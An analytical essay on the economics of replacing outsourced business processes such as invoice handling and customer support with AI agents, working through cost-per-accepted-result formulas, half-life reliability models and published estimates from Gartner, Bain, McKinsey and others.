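# AI agents as a replacement for outsourced business processes: costs, reliability and evidence

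## Outsourced processes and the AI agents proposed to run them

Outsourcing means paying another firm, or a freelancer, to do work that a company could do itself. Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually one with lower wages. The two often go together, but a bank that opens its own accounts office in Manila is offshoring without outsourcing. Contracting out a whole routine function, such as customer support, payroll or invoice handling, to a specialist provider is usually called business process outsourcing (BPO). Software companies and their investors now propose replacing the provider's staff with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a software tool and reads the result until it finishes or stops.

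### What companies send out, and how they pay for it

According to IBM's *How data, automation and AI are transforming Business Process Outsourcing*, sending work to wherever labour costs least has been the central strategy of BPO for years, with some clients outsourcing to save as little as 30%. The work must also be something outsiders can do well, which helps explain why companies outsource invoicing but keep product design. The most suitable work is a bounded process, which has defined inputs, rules and outputs, and a test of whether each item came out right.

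Tan (2025), in *Unbundling the BPO*, puts the outsourcing industry at over $300 billion in 2024 and lists data entry, call centres, medical billing, invoice reconciliation and payroll among its common services. Tan gives other motives for outsourcing besides cost. Volumes vary by season, and annual staff turnover in some functions reaches 30–40%, so many clients are glad to leave recruiting and training to someone else.

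Everest Group's *Outcome-based metrics* explains that clients have traditionally paid for hours, transactions or full-time equivalents (one person's full working time). According to Tan, most providers that bill by the hour add a markup of about 20–30% to the cost of labour. When clients pay per item, the fee doesn't depend on headcount. ISG's *Pricing Models Make the Difference in Business Process Management* gives processed invoices and insurance claims as typical units. Pricing per resolved case is stricter, since the client owes nothing until the provider has settled the customer's problem. The price is accompanied by a service-level agreement, which sets measurable thresholds for things like turnaround time and error rate. Some clients now want to pay for business results, such as the share of overdue debt a collections team recovers. Everest Group reports that most of these deals remain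 hybrids, with a base fee plus bonuses and penalties, and PwC warns that pure outcome contracts are hard to define and govern.

The unit of payment strongly affects a supplier's incentive to automate. EY describes a client that wanted its supplier to automate but paid it per full-time equivalent, so every gain in efficiency cut the supplier's revenue. A provider that bills twenty clerks at cost plus 25% and then finds a way to do the work with five would lose three quarters of both its revenue and its profit. If it charged per invoice instead, it would keep the whole saving, at least until the client renegotiated.

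### Task, process, contract, job

When somebody announces that AI has taken over outsourced work, "work" may stand for any of four things.

A task is a piece of work with a single output, such as reading the total off an invoice and entering it in the right field. An agent has taken over the task when its output passes the same check the clerk's had to pass and nobody is paid to do the task any more. If a clerk still compares every field with the original document, the company is paying for proofreading instead of typing and may not have saved anything.

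A process is a chain of tasks with exceptions, which are items that the normal rules do not cover and that need a decision. An agent that does each task well can still perform poorly on the whole chain, because errors add up. If each of six steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, only about 89% of items (0.98⁶) get through without a mistake. To take over a process, an agent has to handle ordinary items from start to finish, recognise exceptions, and either settle them or pass them to a person (escalation). An agent that escalates a third of its items has taken over only part of the process, and people still have to handle that third.

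An outsourcing contract makes a provider responsible for a process and sets the volumes, price, service levels and liability. An agent replaces a contract when the client stops buying the service because the agent now does the work. Contracts end for many other reasons, so a cancellation alone is weak evidence of replacement. A contract can also continue after the people who did the work have been replaced. *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes AI as becoming an operating layer inside outsourced services. In that arrangement, the provider runs the software and continues to bill the client.

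A job is the set of tasks one person is paid to do, often from several processes. It is lost when the employer stops paying that person and hires no replacement. Tasks can disappear for a long time before that happens. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI is taking over routine enquiries in South Africa's call centres and leaving human staff with harder problems that take longer. These workers still have their jobs, though AI now does some of their tasks.

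### One invoice, handled by people

Suppose a pump maker in Ohio has outsourced the processing of its supplier invoices to an office in Manila. The pump maker orders 200 seals at $5 each. The seals arrive, but the supplier's invoice charges $8 each. The accounting software company Sage Intacct uses this mismatch as an example of an exception.

An invoice arrives as a PDF attached to an email. A clerk in Manila opens it and checks that it is an invoice, not an account statement or a second copy of an invoice already paid. The clerk types the supplier's name, invoice number, date, order number, line items and total into the accounting system. The clerk then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. The quantities agree, but the price is $1,000 on the order and $1,600 on the invoice.

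Until this point the clerk has followed rules, but now somebody has to find out why the price went up. The supplier may have made a mistake, or a buyer in Ohio may have agreed to an increase by phone and never updated the order. The clerk writes to the supplier, and perhaps to the buyer, and sets the invoice aside for some days. When the answer arrives, a manager at the pump maker approves the corrected amount and the clerk posts the invoice, which means entering it in the ledger as a debt the company will pay.

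Little of this takes long except the query, because its answer has to come from outside the office. Tan complains that BPO staff often lack the context and authority to finish a case. The clerk in Manila lacks both, and so would an agent with the same access to the same systems.

### Scripted robots

Companies tried to automate this work well before language models could do it. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows a fixed script through the same screens a person would use, copying data from one program and entering it into another. It appeals to companies because they don't have to alter the underlying programs. Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation*, reviewed 63 publications and found that the processes considered suitable were repetitive, high in volume, governed by rules and had few exceptions. Companies outsource much the same kind of work, and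 business process outsourcing was the most common setting among the review's 15 case studies. Under the definition that the engineering body IEEE adopted in 2017, the software delivers its result "with human exception management", meaning that a person handles the cases the script can't.

Robotic process automation (RPA) ran into too many cases it could not handle. Its predecessors recorded the exact position of each mouse click. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that later versions refer to screen elements, such as a named button or field, which makes them less sensitive to layout changes. They could still fail when a website renamed a field or a supplier redesigned its invoice.

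Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large company that had tried RPA on a single invoice process. Getting it running took over 12 months, $150,000 for the vendor, $100,000 for consultants and the time of three employees. The robot was right 60% of the time at first and reached 95% after six more months. Because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, two full-time staff monitored it. Five people working with the robot now did what had taken twenty, but the company declined to extend RPA to other processes. A hospital in the same study spent about 18 months on its robot and saved a fifth of one person's time. Quarterly updates to its records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the script.

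These are recollections from two organisations, and Wornow and colleagues were proposing an alternative to RPA, so the cases may not be typical. They do show that years ago scripted software could cut the labour in an invoice process by three quarters, and that the cost of setting up and maintaining the software determined how widely it was used.

### The same invoice with an agent

An agent does not need a script for each screen. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a kit that developers use to build agents on its Claude models, describes the cycle an agent follows. The model receives its instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the history of the session so far. It replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. The cycle repeats until the model replies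 without requesting a tool.

The software around the model is called the agent framework. It provides tools, memory, limits and a way to hand work over to people, and developers can also use it to fix the order of steps. *Agentic Systems* (2025) classes a system as a workflow if every step is fixed in advance, even if language models do the work within each step. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on the last result.

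A typical run for the seals might start when a new email triggers the agent, which calls a tool to extract the fields from the PDF. The agent then looks up the supplier, the purchase order and the warehouse record. The comparison shows $8 against $5. Its instructions allow it to accept differences of up to 2%, and this one is 60%, so it searches past correspondence for an agreed price rise and finds none. It sends the supplier a query and ends the run.

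The supplier may take four days to reply, so the framework has to store which invoice the case concerns, what the agent asked and whom, and when to send a reminder. When the reply arrives, the framework starts a new run and gives the model that record. A corrected invoice for $1,000 goes to the manager, and the framework unlocks the tool that posts to the ledger only after the manager approves it.

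In Anthropic's kit, a developer can limit such a loop by capping the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, though neither cap is set by default. The developer can also block particular tools or require a person's approval for them. If the model tries to use a blocked tool, it gets a refusal and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. None of these limits helps if the agent misreads an invoice and doesn't detect the error, because escalation depends on the agent, or some check around it, detecting the problem.

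Products on sale have more safeguards than the run just described. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* divides invoice handling into eleven steps. The first is the arrival of the email, the agent performs six, and a human supervisor is responsible for the other four. The agent uses the accounting program's own screens, reading captions and error messages rather than following a fixed sequence of clicks. It stops if it cannot identify the supplier. It can create a new supplier record if instructed, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it, because companies commonly phone a new supplier to confirm its bank details before paying. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, a person must also approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice.

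Purchase order matching was a late addition to Microsoft's Payables Agent for Business Central. The overview still lists it as unsupported, but Microsoft scheduled a preview for January 2026, and Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that it arrived in version 27.3. *Matching Agent*, from the finance software company Basware, describes the company's own agent, which explains the discrepancy when an invoice fails to match and suggests what to do next, but leaves the decision to a person.

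Not all these stops are failures of the technology. The clerk in Manila could not approve the invoice either, because companies separate entering a debt from authorising it so that no one person can do both. The manager's signature was never part of the outsourced work. But a supervisor's review of the agent's drafts is new labour, and it has to be weighed against the typing the agent replaces.

Scripts can still do some jobs better than agents. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) used a script and an agent to download breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. They ran the test twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Each report cost $0.030 with the script and $0.187 with the agent. Of the 142 reports that should have been downloaded, the script missed none and the agent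 missed five, all in the first round.

The comparison puts agents at a disadvantage. Schulz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model far behind the best of late 2026, and the portal's layout never changed during the test, although agents should have the advantage when layouts change. Their cost figures also leave out the labour of writing and repairing the software. Over the two rounds, the script cost roughly $22 less to run than the agent, a saving that paying a programmer to repair it would quickly use up. At a million reports, the saving would be $157,000, which would easily justify repairing the script.

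In practice the two are blending. In that test, ordinary code already handled filtering, file capture and duplicate checks for the agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that many established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call an agent. The pump maker could sensibly use a script for the steps that never vary and call the agent for the rest.

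### The strong claim and the weak one

The strongest claim is that AI agents will run the outsourced process and the contract will end. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told a summit in India in February 2026 that IT services and BPO firms could "almost completely disappear" within five years, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Tan is less aggressive about timing but also expects clients to bring the work back in-house and have software do it with limited human participation. Tan writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invites start-ups competing with BPO providers to get in touch, so the forecast may reflect the firm's interest in those start-ups.

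The weaker claim is that fewer people can handle the same volume of work. Forrester's *AI Is Redefining BPO* takes roughly this view. It expects a workforce that is leaner in some areas, with people still needed to handle exceptions and supervise the AI, and calls wholesale replacement "too simple" a story. Forrester sells research and advice on the BPO market, so it has a stake in the industry's survival.

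How much the two claims differ in practice depends heavily on the exceptions. If the Manila office has twenty clerks, one invoice in five might be an exception, with exceptions taking up half of the clerks' time. An agent that handled every ordinary invoice perfectly, with no one checking, would then automate 80% of the invoices but 50% of the labour, leaving enough work for ten clerks. The weak claim would be true, but the pump maker would still need a provider or ten people of its own. For the strong claim to be true, the agent would also have to settle most of the exceptions, or leave so few that the pump maker's existing accounts staff could handle them.

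The ten clerks can lose their jobs even if the strong claim is false. If the provider charges per invoice and installs the agent itself, it can dismiss them and keep the contract.

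## Economic models of when an agent replaces an outsourced worker

The cost per accepted result includes the price of running the agent, the work of checking its output and redoing what is wrong, and the harm to the company from mistakes that nobody catches. An agent makes economic sense when this total is lower than the cost of getting the same result from a person.

### Cost per accepted result

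For a single invoice, the agent's attempt costs *a*, reviewing it costs *r*, and having a person do the work from scratch costs *h*. The agent is right with probability *p*. Review misses a share *m* of the agent's errors, and each missed error costs *L*. A person working alone makes undetected errors at a rate *e*.

The company pays a + r every time. The agent gets the invoice wrong with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer catches a share 1 − m of those errors, so a person has to redo the invoice with probability (1 − p)(1 − m). The other errors get through and cost L each. The two expected costs are therefore:

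Agent: a + r + (1 − p)(1 − m)h + (1 − p)mL

Person: h + eL

As a made-up but plausible example, suppose a clerk in Manila takes 20 minutes to process an invoice and costs $9 an hour including overheads, so h is $3. The agent's attempt costs $0.40, and five minutes of review at the same hourly rate costs $0.75. The agent is right 90% of the time, review misses a tenth of its errors, and the clerk makes an undetected error on one invoice in 200.

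The agent then costs $0.40 + $0.75 + $0.27 + 0.01L, or $1.42 + 0.01L, and the clerk costs $3 + 0.005L. When L is zero, the agent is $1.58 cheaper. But it lets through twice as many bad invoices, so each extra dollar of L reduces that saving by half a cent, and the two cost the same when L is about $316.

A third option is to use the agent without review, which costs a + (1 − p)L, or $0.40 + 0.10L.

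| Loss from a missed error | Agent, no review | Agent with review | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.40 | $1.52 | $3.05 |
| $50 | $5.40 | $1.92 | $3.25 |
| $316 | $32.00 | $4.58 | $4.58 |
| $1,000 | $100.40 | $11.42 | $8.00 |

With these numbers, the agent without review is cheapest if a missed error costs less than about $11. The reviewed agent is cheapest between $11 and $316, and the clerk is cheapest above $316.

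The formula omits the chance that the person who redoes a rejected invoice also gets it wrong. Including that chance lowers the threshold from $316 to about $290. The formula also omits the good work that reviewers sometimes reject and the cost of installing the software.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI output with professionals' work on the same assignments, adds up the costs of the model's attempt, an expert's review and the expert's time redoing whatever the model didn't do better. This is the formula above with m and L set to zero, so it assumes that reviewers miss nothing. Even with this generous assumption, review and rework reduce the savings.

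A company can choose which of the agent's outputs to review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single fields on a document. Review pays when q < 1 − s − c/L, where q is the probability that the field is right, s is the share of fields still wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the cost of a mistake. If a check costs $0.10 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, a supplier's bank account number, where a mistake costs $100, should go to a reviewer unless the agent is at least 98.9% likely to be right. For a delivery note number, where a mistake costs $1, the threshold is 89%. A single confidence cut-off for the whole invoice would therefore waste money on some fields and let through expensive errors on others. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so if the agent is overconfident, fields that need review will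 be skipped.

### Why critical work stays with people

The last row of the table shows the economic case for leaving critical functions with people. When an error is expensive enough, the agent's low running cost hardly matters, and whichever of the agent or the worker makes fewer undetected errors costs less overall.

L is an average, so a rare, expensive error can account for most of it. Suppose that of 100 missed errors, 99 cost $10 each to fix and one sends $40,000 to the wrong account. The average loss is about $410, which is past the threshold even though nearly every error is trivial.

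But high stakes favour people only if people let through fewer errors than the reviewed agent. The clerk is cheaper when L is $1,000 because the reviewed agent lets through 1% of invoices with errors and the clerk only 0.5%. If the agent were right more than 95% of the time, and review still caught nine errors in ten, the agent would let through fewer errors than the clerk and be cheaper at every value of L. A company deciding whether to keep people on critical work can measure both error rates.

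The share of errors that reviewers miss, m, may not stay constant. If an agent is right 97% of the time and reviewers miss a tenth of its errors, 0.3% of invoices go through with errors. If the reviewers get bored and start to miss a third, the figure goes back to 1%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more labour. It also notes that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

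### What a low wage does to the calculation

If a clerk in Ohio who costs $36 an hour handles the same invoice, the item costs $12 and five minutes of review costs $3. With everything else unchanged, the agent stays cheaper until L reaches about $1,500, nearly five times the Manila figure. Because the saving comes from the clerk's wage, it is smaller where wages are low, but the pump maker's loss from paying the wrong supplier is the same wherever the clerk works.

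Review becomes a much bigger problem if it has to be done in the company's home country. Suppose the pump maker wants its own staff in Ohio to check the agent's invoices. The agent then costs $0.40 + $3 + $0.27, or $3.67, per invoice before counting missed errors, while the clerk in Manila costs $3. Even if missed errors did no harm, the break-even point would be under four minutes of an Ohio employee's time per invoice, compared with over 17 minutes if the agent were replacing an Ohio clerk.

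The gap is wider for more demanding work. Expert reviews in *GDPval* took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. At $9 an hour, $86 would pay an outsourced worker to do the work for about nine and a half hours, although that worker may not have the expert's skills.

### The half-life model

Processing an invoice is a short task, but many outsourced jobs, such as building a software feature or reconciling a year of accounts, take hours or days. Agents are generally less reliable on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this with a 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

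Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, with minutes counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

Chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the task length and T is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of five hours succeeds on 25% of ten-hour tasks and about 6% of twenty-hour ones. One explanation is that errors add up over the steps of a long task and agents are bad at recovering from early errors.

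Under this rule, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long as the half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of five hours would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of just over four minutes or less.

Suppose a company reruns the agent until it succeeds. This takes 2^(t/T) attempts on average, where t is the hours a person needs for the task and T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If a person costs w an hour and the agent costs c for each hour's worth of human work, the task costs wt with the person and, on average, ct × 2^(t/T) with the agent. The agent's cost grows exponentially with task length while the person's grows linearly, so the person is cheaper for any task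 longer than T × log₂(w/c). If c is more than w, the agent is never cheaper.

The base case in Stakenborg's *Agent Economics* (2026) assumes a half-life of five hours and 80 agent steps per hour of human work, at $0.22 a step, so c, the agent's cost per hour of human work, is $17.60. Compared with skilled labour at $150 an hour, the agent breaks even at a task length of about 15 and a half hours. The table in the first version gives higher costs than the main equation implies, such as $42.70 rather than about $20 for a one-hour task. The difference appears to be an oversight cost that the equation omits. An update a day later (Stakenborg, 2026) lists $20 for the same task and counts review separately, at 20% of the human task time for every attempt.

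The update also includes a gentler alternative to the half-life model. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. The chance of success is then 0.5^((t/T)^κ). This is the same as the half-life model when κ is 1, while a lower κ means that failures are concentrated near the start of the task. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Stakenborg uses 0.7. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

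Under the "gentler" model, agents succeed more often on long tasks but less often on short ones. In Stakenborg's tables, success rises from 3.6% to 12.5% on a 24-hour task and falls from 96.6% to 91.8% on a 15-minute task. Outsourced items often take closer to 15 minutes than 24 hours, so the failure rate more than doubles for much of this work.

### One row at an offshore wage

Stakenborg's estimate uses a rate of $150 an hour, which is typical of a well-paid professional in a rich country. The rows below compare her result for an eight-hour task (κ = 0.7, five-hour horizon) with the same calculation at $9 an hour for both the worker and the reviewer.

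| Eight-hour task | At $150 an hour | At $9 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Computing cost | $369 | $369 |
| Review | $629 | $38 |
| Agent's total | $998 | $407 |
| Person | $1,200 | $72 |
| Agent's cost relative to person's | 0.83 | 5.6 |

The agent goes from slightly cheaper to more than five times as expensive. If the client's own staff did the review at $150 an hour, the agent's total would stay at $998 and the ratio would be nearly 14.

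The recomputed row also reverses one of Stakenborg's main conclusions. She argues that extending the horizon matters far more than cutting the cost per step, and that human review is the larger expense. Both are true at $150 an hour, but at $9 an hour computing is over 90% of the agent's bill, and no horizon is long enough to make the agent cheaper than a person. Even an agent that never failed would cost $141 in computing and $14 in review for a day's work that a person does for $72. The price per step would have to fall from 22 cents to about two, which is the bottom of the range Stakenborg gives for agents in early 2026.

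The result is therefore very sensitive to the kind of work. The invoice agent above cost $0.40 for work that takes a person 20 minutes, or $1.20 per hour of human work, about a fifteenth of Stakenborg's figure. With that cost, a $9 wage and a five-hour half-life, the half-life formula again gives a break-even of about 14.5 hours, excluding review. Whether agents can undercut offshore labour depends first on which of these costs is closer to actual prices.

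### How far to trust the curve

The five-hour horizon is out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models were approaching or had passed.

A deeper problem is that the estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. An accounts office wants reliability closer to 99%, where the data barely constrain the horizon. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

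Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish whether the risk of failure falls during a task. A mix of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same declining pattern because only the easy tasks survive to long durations. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its follow-up work, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, a disadvantage for an agent that has to click through an accounting program. In one test on complete freelance projects, success did not fall with project length. I would use the half-life model only for its general argument that retries get expensive as reliability drops, not to predict how an agent will do on a given outsourced job.

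### Splitting long tasks

A company can split a forty-hour task into pieces, check each one and rerun only the pieces that failed, so that a failure wastes hours of work instead of a week. In the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of five hours takes 256 attempts on average to complete a forty-hour task in one go, which costs about $180,000 in computing at Stakenborg's prices. If the task is split into 20 two-hour pieces, each piece takes an average of 1.3 attempts and the total is about $930, excluding the cost of checking.

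Whether splitting a long task helps depends on whether someone checks each piece and reruns the ones that fail. In Stakenborg's update, with a horizon of 40 hours, splitting an 80-hour task into eight pieces and rerunning any that fail cuts its cost from $11,741 to about $5,100, plus the cost of coordination. Splitting a 160-hour plan among ten agents without reruns lowers its chance of success from 16% to under 3%, because all ten have to succeed the first time and each new agent starts again in the risky early phase of the Weibull curve.

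Zhao's argument about mixtures implies that this early phase may not be real. Zhao's experiments give a separate reason to prefer short pieces of work. In four tests, two open models were less accurate on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was synthetic, but if office work shows a similar effect, a piece of work would be easier for an agent when assigned separately than as part of a longer job.

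The clearest success for splitting a task into small steps is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). It used a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves, gave the model one step at a time, and chose each step by a vote among repeated answers. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew. The model with the lowest price per token wasn't the cheapest to use, and neither was the one with the fewest errors, because the cost per accepted result depends on both price and error rate. But every step in such a puzzle has a definite right answer and needs little context. Voting also fails wherever the model's most common answer is wrong.

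Retries have the same weakness. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the tasks it always fails wastes money, so a sensible company would stop after an attempt or two and hand the item to a person, as the first formula assumes.

The objection that long work can be split into short tasks holds for much of BPO, because the work already arrives in separate pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a year's invoices can be counted the same way. Work is harder to split when each step depends on what the last one revealed, as in debugging a complex system. Even perfect splitting removes only the cost of failed attempts, not the cost of one successful pass, so an agent that costs $17.60 an hour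 would still be more expensive than a clerk who costs $9.

### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases its model on the difference between doing work and checking it. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it keeps falling as these grow. The cost of verifying the result is the checker's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by the checker's experience. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a bad investment. Computing power can grow much faster than human experience, so the cost of automating falls faster than the cost of verifying.

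A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage. It can verify the result when checking costs less than its budget for verification. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will go beyond safe uses and deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, because the firm gets the savings and others bear much of the harm.

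In the invoice example, this can happen if a missed error costs $200 in total but the contract limits the provider's liability to $10. With the full loss counted, an unreviewed agent costs $20.40 per invoice and a reviewed one $3.42. The provider, which bears only its capped share, pays $1.40 without review and $1.52 with it. Skipping the review saves the provider 12 cents per invoice but raises the two companies' combined cost by about $17. The paper's remedy is to make whoever deploys the agent bear more of the loss, through liability rules or insurance. In outsourcing, a client can do some of this by writing a higher liability cap into the contract.

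The paper adds two reasons why checking may get harder. People learn to judge difficult cases by doing routine ones, so automating junior work reduces the supply of future checkers. A BPO office that gives every ordinary invoice to an agent would eventually have to assign exceptions to people who had never processed an ordinary invoice. Firms will also be tempted to have one AI check another, and if the two share blind spots, the check will miss important errors.

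The second warning is too broad when errors cost little. In the invoice example, an AI reviewer that costs $0.05 and misses half of the agent's mistakes is still the cheapest option when a missed error costs between $4 and about $20. The danger is that a company believes its AI reviewer misses a tenth of the errors when it misses half, and uses it on invoices where errors cost hundreds of dollars.

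Catalini and colleagues assume how the two costs behave and derive the consequences, but they don't estimate either cost for real tasks. Their argument applies least to the bounded processes at the core of outsourced work, because these come with a way to check the result. It applies more to exceptions and to work such as customer support, where a wrong promise may go unnoticed until the customer complains months later.

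### Which workers go first

*AI's first substitution*, by the spending-software company Ramp, gives the usual argument for expecting AI to replace contracted workers first. A company can let a freelancer's contract expire without severance or a formal dismissal process. Freelance work also tends to come as well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company, so somebody has already written the instructions an agent would need. Much of this also applies to BPO. Contracts come up for renewal, and staff turnover is so high that a provider can shrink quickly by not replacing the people who leave.

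METR's data fit this argument. An agent's work most resembles that of a new hire or remote contractor. METR's human testers have little background on the task, so its time horizons compare agents with these workers rather than with experienced employees.

The counter-argument is that cheap labour is the hardest to undercut. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, automation happens when it costs less than the wage, so at any given level of computing power a lower wage leaves fewer tasks worth automating. In the invoice example, if a missed error costs $50, the agent saves $1.33 per invoice by replacing the clerk in Manila and $7.27 by replacing the one in Ohio. A company that paid a vendor and consultants $250,000, as the one in Wornow and colleagues' study did, would have to process about 188,000 invoices to recover that sum if it replaced the Manila clerk, and about 34,000 if it replaced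 the Ohio clerk.

Easy dismissal would have to save a lot of money to offset this difference. A clerk who works 2,000 hours a year handles 6,000 of these invoices, so replacing the Ohio clerk saves about $35,600 a year more than replacing the Manila clerk. Severance and other costs of dismissing the Ohio clerk would have to total roughly half a year's pay to cancel that difference in the first year, and the extra saving would continue in later years.

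The clerks in Ohio and Manila usually do different work, although the comparison assumes they do the same. Companies sent the well-specified items abroad long ago, and what stayed in Ohio is harder to specify. An agent will probably do worse on the Ohio work, but because wages there are higher, it can be much less accurate and still save as much per item as in Manila. If reviewers still caught nine errors in ten, an agent that was right 52% of the time in Ohio would match the savings from one that was right 90% of the time in Manila. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, which is plausible for work without a clear test, the Ohio agent would have to be right 76% of the time.

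## Published cost comparisons between agents and offshore workers

The invoice example used made-up prices, and its outcome depended on whether an agent costs closer to $1 or $18 for each hour of human work it does. Published estimates vary about as widely. Tan makes the investor's case that agents will save clients a great deal. The research company Gartner (2026) forecasts that agents will cost more than many offshore workers, and the consultancy Bain says some already do. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* breaks down the cost of running agents in banks. Ord, who proposed the half-life model, has also estimated what agents cost per hour of human work.

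| Estimate | Interest | Unit | Agent's side | Human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Invests in companies that sell agents | None (gives the share of cases resolved) | No costs given | Labour plus a 20–30% markup |
| Gartner | Sells research to customer service managers | Resolved case | Computing, vendors' profits, specialist staff | Offshore staff, no figure |
| Bain | Sells advice on adopting AI | Task | Agents and tokens, no figure | Offshore staff, no figure |
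| McKinsey | Sells advice on adopting AI | Completed bank onboarding | Tokens, infrastructure, maintenance, human oversight | $50–150 per customer, location not given |
| Ord | Academic researcher | Hour of human work | Tokens only | $120 an hour for a software engineer |

None of the five published comparisons covers the full cost of both an agent and an offshore worker for the same work. That would require actual prices from software vendors and outsourcing firms.

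### The case for large savings

Customer support is the largest part of the BPO market, at over $100 billion a year, and Tan considers it one of the clearest opportunities for agents. Agents work all night and answer without a queue, even during a holiday rush. Tan reports that agents from the start-up Decagon resolve "upwards of 80%" of support queries. A customer of Camber, which automates medical billing, had 80% fewer claims denied on first submission and spent half as much time on claims and billing, at no extra cost. Tan also expects cheaper support to expand the market, because companies can serve customers who weren't worth the expense before.

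A client can't calculate savings from the resolution rate alone, and Tan doesn't give the price of each resolution or the cost of the unresolved 20% of cases. Andreessen Horowitz warns that its posts use unverified information from third parties, including companies its funds have invested in.

An offshore provider that adds a 20–30% markup to $100 of labour charges the client $120–130, so eliminating the markup would save only 17–23% of the bill. To save the client more than that, an agent has to do the work for less than the offshore worker costs.

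### Gartner's forecast of $3 per resolved case

Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer service case, which is more than many offshore workers cost per case. It gives three reasons. Data centres are getting more expensive. AI vendors have been subsidising their prices to grow and will have to start making a profit. Companies will also give AI more complex cases, which use more tokens and require expensive specialists to set up.

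Gartner's Emily Potosky told CX Dive that companies are now buying expensive technology to replace cheaper people, whereas they used to buy cheap technology to replace expensive people. CX Dive also lists costs that buyers don't expect, such as managing the agents' access credentials and acquiring new data. Gartner expects that by 2028, laws guaranteeing access to a human will raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30%, so companies would have to keep staff or even rehire them.

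The press release doesn't show how Gartner arrived at $3, and some of its reasons are stronger than others. So far, the price of a given level of capability has kept falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's newest top model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the previous version. But a vendor can cut its list price without covering its costs, so the warning about subsidies could still be right.

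The argument from complex cases is weaker, because people also take longer on them. At $12 an hour, a case that takes a worker 25 minutes costs $5, so an agent that resolved it for $3 would still be cheaper.

In Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, Alasdair Miller of Sabio, a company that sells AI customer service systems, blames high AI costs on the way vendors charge. He says a vendor that bills for consumption earns more when its agent wastes tokens. Under one of Sabio's contracts, the client pays per completed interaction, plus a bonus if the customer doesn't have to get in touch again.

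Such a contract gives the vendor a reason to save tokens and makes the client's bill easier to predict, but it doesn't make computing cheaper. If a resolution costs the vendor $3, the vendor can't sell it for $1 indefinitely under any kind of contract.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Bain says that agents already cost more than offshore staff in some domains, which it calls "sparse" but doesn't name. According to its figures, the price per token fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025, while token consumption grew to 4.5 times its earlier level. Total spending on tokens therefore rose to 2.25 times what it was.

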